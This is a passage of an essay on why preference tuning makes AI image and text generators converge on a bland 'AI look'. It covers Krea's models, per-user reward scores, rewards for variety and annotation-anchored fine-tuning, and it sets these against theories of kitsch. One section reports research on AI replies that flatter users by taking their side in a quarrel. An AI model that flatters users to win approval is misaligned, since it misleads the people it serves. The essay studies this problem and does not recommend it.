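Krea, which makes AI design tools, tried to avoid averaging tastes altogether. In July 2025, it and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.1 Dev, released the generator FLUX.1 Krea. Krea designed it to avoid the "AI look", by which it meant waxy skin, blurred backgrounds and bland compositions.

According to LoraAI's *BFL & Krea Release Major Open-Source Image Model Focused on Ultra-Realistic Details*, Krea thought that data from many people helps with lettering and anatomy, where there is a right answer, but that mixing people's aesthetic tastes is almost adversarial. The result would disappoint both someone who loves photographs and someone who loves minimalist drawings. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, lists the symptoms as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a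 collapse in the range of colour.

Krea therefore started from a version of FLUX that had not yet acquired the look. It fine-tuned this version on images its staff had picked by hand, along with some from its own earlier generator. It then tuned the new model on choices annotators had made to fit one artistic direction. The whole process used fewer than a million examples.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the generator "opinionated" and reports that it matched the company's commercial FLUX1.1 [pro] in tests of human preference. The announcement gives no figures and is a developer's account of its own product. If the claim is right, it is a problem for the theory that averaging causes the AI look. The tests presumably pooled the choices of people with different tastes, and overall those people liked pictures made to one company's taste as much as the usual kind. So either Krea's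 taste was already popular, or pooled choices don't have to favour the AI look and earlier developers used poor reward models.

Nobody trained a second version on the same number of choices from people with mixed tastes, so other differences could explain the improvement. Krea's lead researcher suggested some of these in a discussion on Hacker News. He had tried rewarding the generator for pictures that a classifier didn't recognise as AI-generated, with little success, and found that fine-tuning on good photorealistic images was the most reliable method. He also described having to compromise between a "stable, collapsed, boring model" and an unstable but more diverse one. That compromise depends on how strongly developers tune the model, whoever's taste they use. One participant thought that a rival generator, Wan 2.2, avoided the AI look and that Krea's didn't.

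Some independent evidence supports Krea. In Guo and colleagues' emotion test, it did better than FLUX.1 Dev on anger and sadness, while DanceFlux did worse. This shows that preference tuning need not remove unpleasant feelings, but Krea's advantage could equally come from better training choices or from tuning to a single taste.

Relying on one person's taste doesn't necessarily prevent kitsch either. Schuhmann chose the mixture of training data for the LAION predictor to suit his own taste, and the predictor still gave high scores to almost every glowing street scene by Cortès and Blanchard. But he was choosing among other people's average ratings, so this is only a partial test of one person's taste.

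### What changed with Krea 2

By 2026 Krea had stopped advertising its models as opinionated. In its launch post for Krea 2, the company says it wants AI to be a creative medium that feels "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". Users can supply pictures whose style they like, mix several styles and adjust how strongly each one affects the result. These pictures are direct examples of a user's taste, so nobody has to infer it from ratings.

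Lee, Millon and colleagues say in *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026) that they used aesthetic scores only to discard extremely poor images, never to show their image generator more of the high-scoring ones. They kept AI-generated pictures out of the first stage of training because they found that even a small proportion biased the output. But they still trained for approval in the final round of reinforcement learning, using an aesthetic reward model trained on in-house annotators' choices between pictures.

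Lee and colleagues used a prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description for the image generator. They trained it partly on scores for the finished pictures. They warn that such a model can learn a single safe "house style", especially when the image scores dominate. To prevent this, they also rewarded it for producing pictures that differed from one another. When they gradually reduced that reward, the pictures quickly became less varied, so they kept it throughout training.

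If Krea's own annotators supplied the image scores, as they did for its aesthetic reward model, then a small group with a shared idea of what looks good produced a house style too, which is evidence against averaging as the whole explanation. The strength of tuning may also matter. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes the largest version as having had "softer post-training" and producing rawer, more textured and more flexible pictures. That version is also more than twice the size of the medium one, which could account for some of the difference.

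### A score for each person

Developers could go further than Krea and fit a separate score to each user, or to each group of users with similar tastes. Nobody would have to accept a compromise, but each person could end up with less variety.

In the sea example, the pooled score put the sunset 0.41 ahead of its rivals. Individuals are usually more consistent than crowds. A woman who loves storms might choose the storm over either of the other pictures nine times out of ten, which would put it ln 9, or about 2.2, ahead in her personal score. If the pictures were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, tuning on the pooled score would produce 58 sunsets for every storm, while tuning on her score would produce about 3.5 billion storms for every sunset. Developers would have to raise β to about 0.54 to give her as much variety as the pooled score did.

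If everyone else is equally consistent, 40 per cent of all the pictures will be storms, 40 per cent abstracts and 20 per cent sunsets. The effective number of distinct outputs across all users rises from 1.2 to 2.9, but for any one user it is 1. A study that collected one picture from each user would show a large improvement in variety because it could not measure the variety each user gets.

Ordinary reward models do not yet do this well. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 sets of four answers written in different styles. For each answer, a language model wrote a request that the answer suited better than the other three did. For example, one request asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best reward model gave the right answer the top score 49 per cent of the time, compared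 with 25 per cent for guessing. These requests made the preference fairly plain, whereas a personal score would require inferring it from a few ratings, and people's ratings vary from day to day. But the reward models were general-purpose, so the result is better evidence of the need for personal scores than of how well such scores would work.

Flattery is the best evidence that seeking approval can cause problems without any averaging. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side in a quarrel. Each person was judging advice about their own dispute, so this preference can't be a compromise between different tastes. Fitting a separate score to each user would capture exactly which compliments that user falls for. It might also capture that some users can't stand compliments, which a pooled score would miss.

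### Rewarding variety

Another approach is to go on using pooled scores but reward the generator for giving different answers. DiverseGRPO's bonus for unusual pictures works this way. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies the idea to text with a method called mode-conditioned reinforcement learning, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. The instructions say only "You are role 3", for example, and the model works out during training what role 3 should do differently. Six roles answer the same request, and each answer earns

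reward = quality + (distance from the most similar other answer, if good enough) − penalties

The penalties discourage superficial ways of being different, such as switching language or rambling. The researchers set the threshold for a good enough answer by scoring five answers from the model as it was before this training. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If the scores were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and the fraction were a half, the threshold would be 3.5. An answer that scored below the old average of 5 could then still earn the reward for variety, as long as it wasn't so unpopular that it scored below 3.5.

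The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in this way. When they asked for a shade of blue a hundred times, the original model named 18 different shades and the trained one named 40. On four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, an embedding-based Vendi score, which measures variety, rose by 94 per cent. The model also did better on tests of general ability. The variety appears only when the instructions include a role number, so someone who asks for a single story in the ordinary way gains nothing unless the app adds one behind the scenes.

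In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address supervised fine-tuning instead. They found that training a model on more fine-tuning examples made its stories less varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the order reversed after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that larger models imitate a narrow set of examples more closely.

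Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. During its first training, the model sees each document with a short label that gives its topic, the kind of writing, the main action and the people involved. It learns to produce a label first and then a matching text. During fine-tuning it still sees labels, but the researchers switch off learning for that part, so the model improves its answers without learning to prefer the labels in the fine-tuning set. In symbols, for a request x, an answer y and a label z,

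P(y given x) = Σ R(z given x) × Q(y given x and z)

where the sum runs over all possible labels. R keeps the range of subjects from the first training, and Q takes its style and helpfulness from fine-tuning. With a model of 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in story variety between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model.

Springer and colleagues' method restores variety without changing anyone's preferences, which is strong evidence that some sameness comes from training choices. D²-Align did something similar for images by correcting a biased reward model. But Springer and colleagues' method applies to fine-tuning. If developers later ran reinforcement learning on people's approval without protecting the labels, the model could learn to pick only those that lead to popular stories.

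### Many kinds of kitsch

Greenberg would dislike the personal score most. He complained that Repin had already done the viewer's work, and a generator that knew which effects move a particular viewer could do that work more thoroughly than any magazine illustrator. Adorno and Horkheimer described companies offering each income group its own grade of the same product, and personal scores would extend this to individuals. Greenberg might have more sympathy for a team that follows its own taste, since he admired artists who ignored the market. But Krea was making a product for customers, and a realistic photograph takes no more effort to enjoy than a glossy one. He would probably see the six numbered roles as a mechanical way to produce new twists.

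Kulka judges each picture on its own, so variety across a set doesn't make any one picture less kitsch by his standard. Six roles could produce pictures of a kitten, a palm beach, a crying child, an old lighthouse, a bride and a puppy, which would score well for diversity but all be kitsch. Annotation-anchored training would do more to avoid kitsch as he defines it, at least with vague requests. People write about tax law and drainage as well as lost dogs, and a model that kept the whole range would sometimes choose a subject that nobody finds charming. A personal score would lead a model to choose such subjects only for users who already like them.

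Solomon has the least reason to object to a personal score, since people who enjoy tenderness would get it and someone who wanted a bleak funeral could have one. He might even object to compulsory variety on behalf of the woman who watches the same film about a lost dog every December. His position is again weak on flattery, because a person can enjoy a false belief about a quarrel as sincerely as they enjoy a film.

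### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could start with an image generator that has had no preference tuning and ask sixty people, half of them with an art education, to choose the picture they prefer in each of several hundred pairs it generated. They would tune one copy of the generator on a sample of everyone's choices and a separate copy on each person's choices, using the same number of pairs every time. They would tune one more copy on choices made by coin toss.

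It would be fairer to stop training each copy once it had drifted a set distance from the original than to use the same β for every copy. The researchers would then repeat the comparison at a greater distance. One person's consistent choices produce larger gaps between scores than pooled choices do, so with the same β the personal copies would change more and might look kitschier for that reason alone. A separate panel, unaware of which copy made which picture, would judge how well the pictures met Kulka's three conditions.

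| Main cause | What the panel should find |
|---|---|
| Averaging tastes | The pooled copy's pictures are kitschier than those of most personal copies. |
| Seeking approval | The personal copies' pictures are about as kitschy as the pooled copy's, though in different ways, and stronger tuning makes them all kitschier. |
| Particular training choices | The coin-toss copy becomes kitschy too, or the kitsch largely disappears when researchers keep the same choices but change the training method. |

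The causes could also combine. If the art-educated people's personal copies avoided kitsch and the other personal copies didn't, whether a generator produced kitsch would depend on whose approval it was trained to seek, as Bourdieu might have predicted.

A cheaper test could use the commissions from Komar and Melamid's public meetings, which Seemel says read like prompts for an image generator. Researchers could collect a hundred such descriptions from people today, generate a picture for each, and mix in some landscapes based on the winning answers to a new poll. Strangers would then judge all the pictures. If they found the guide dog in Fairbanks as kitschy as the lake with George Washington, averaging could hardly be the main cause. The person who grew up in that house should also judge the picture, and might see much in it that the strangers can't.
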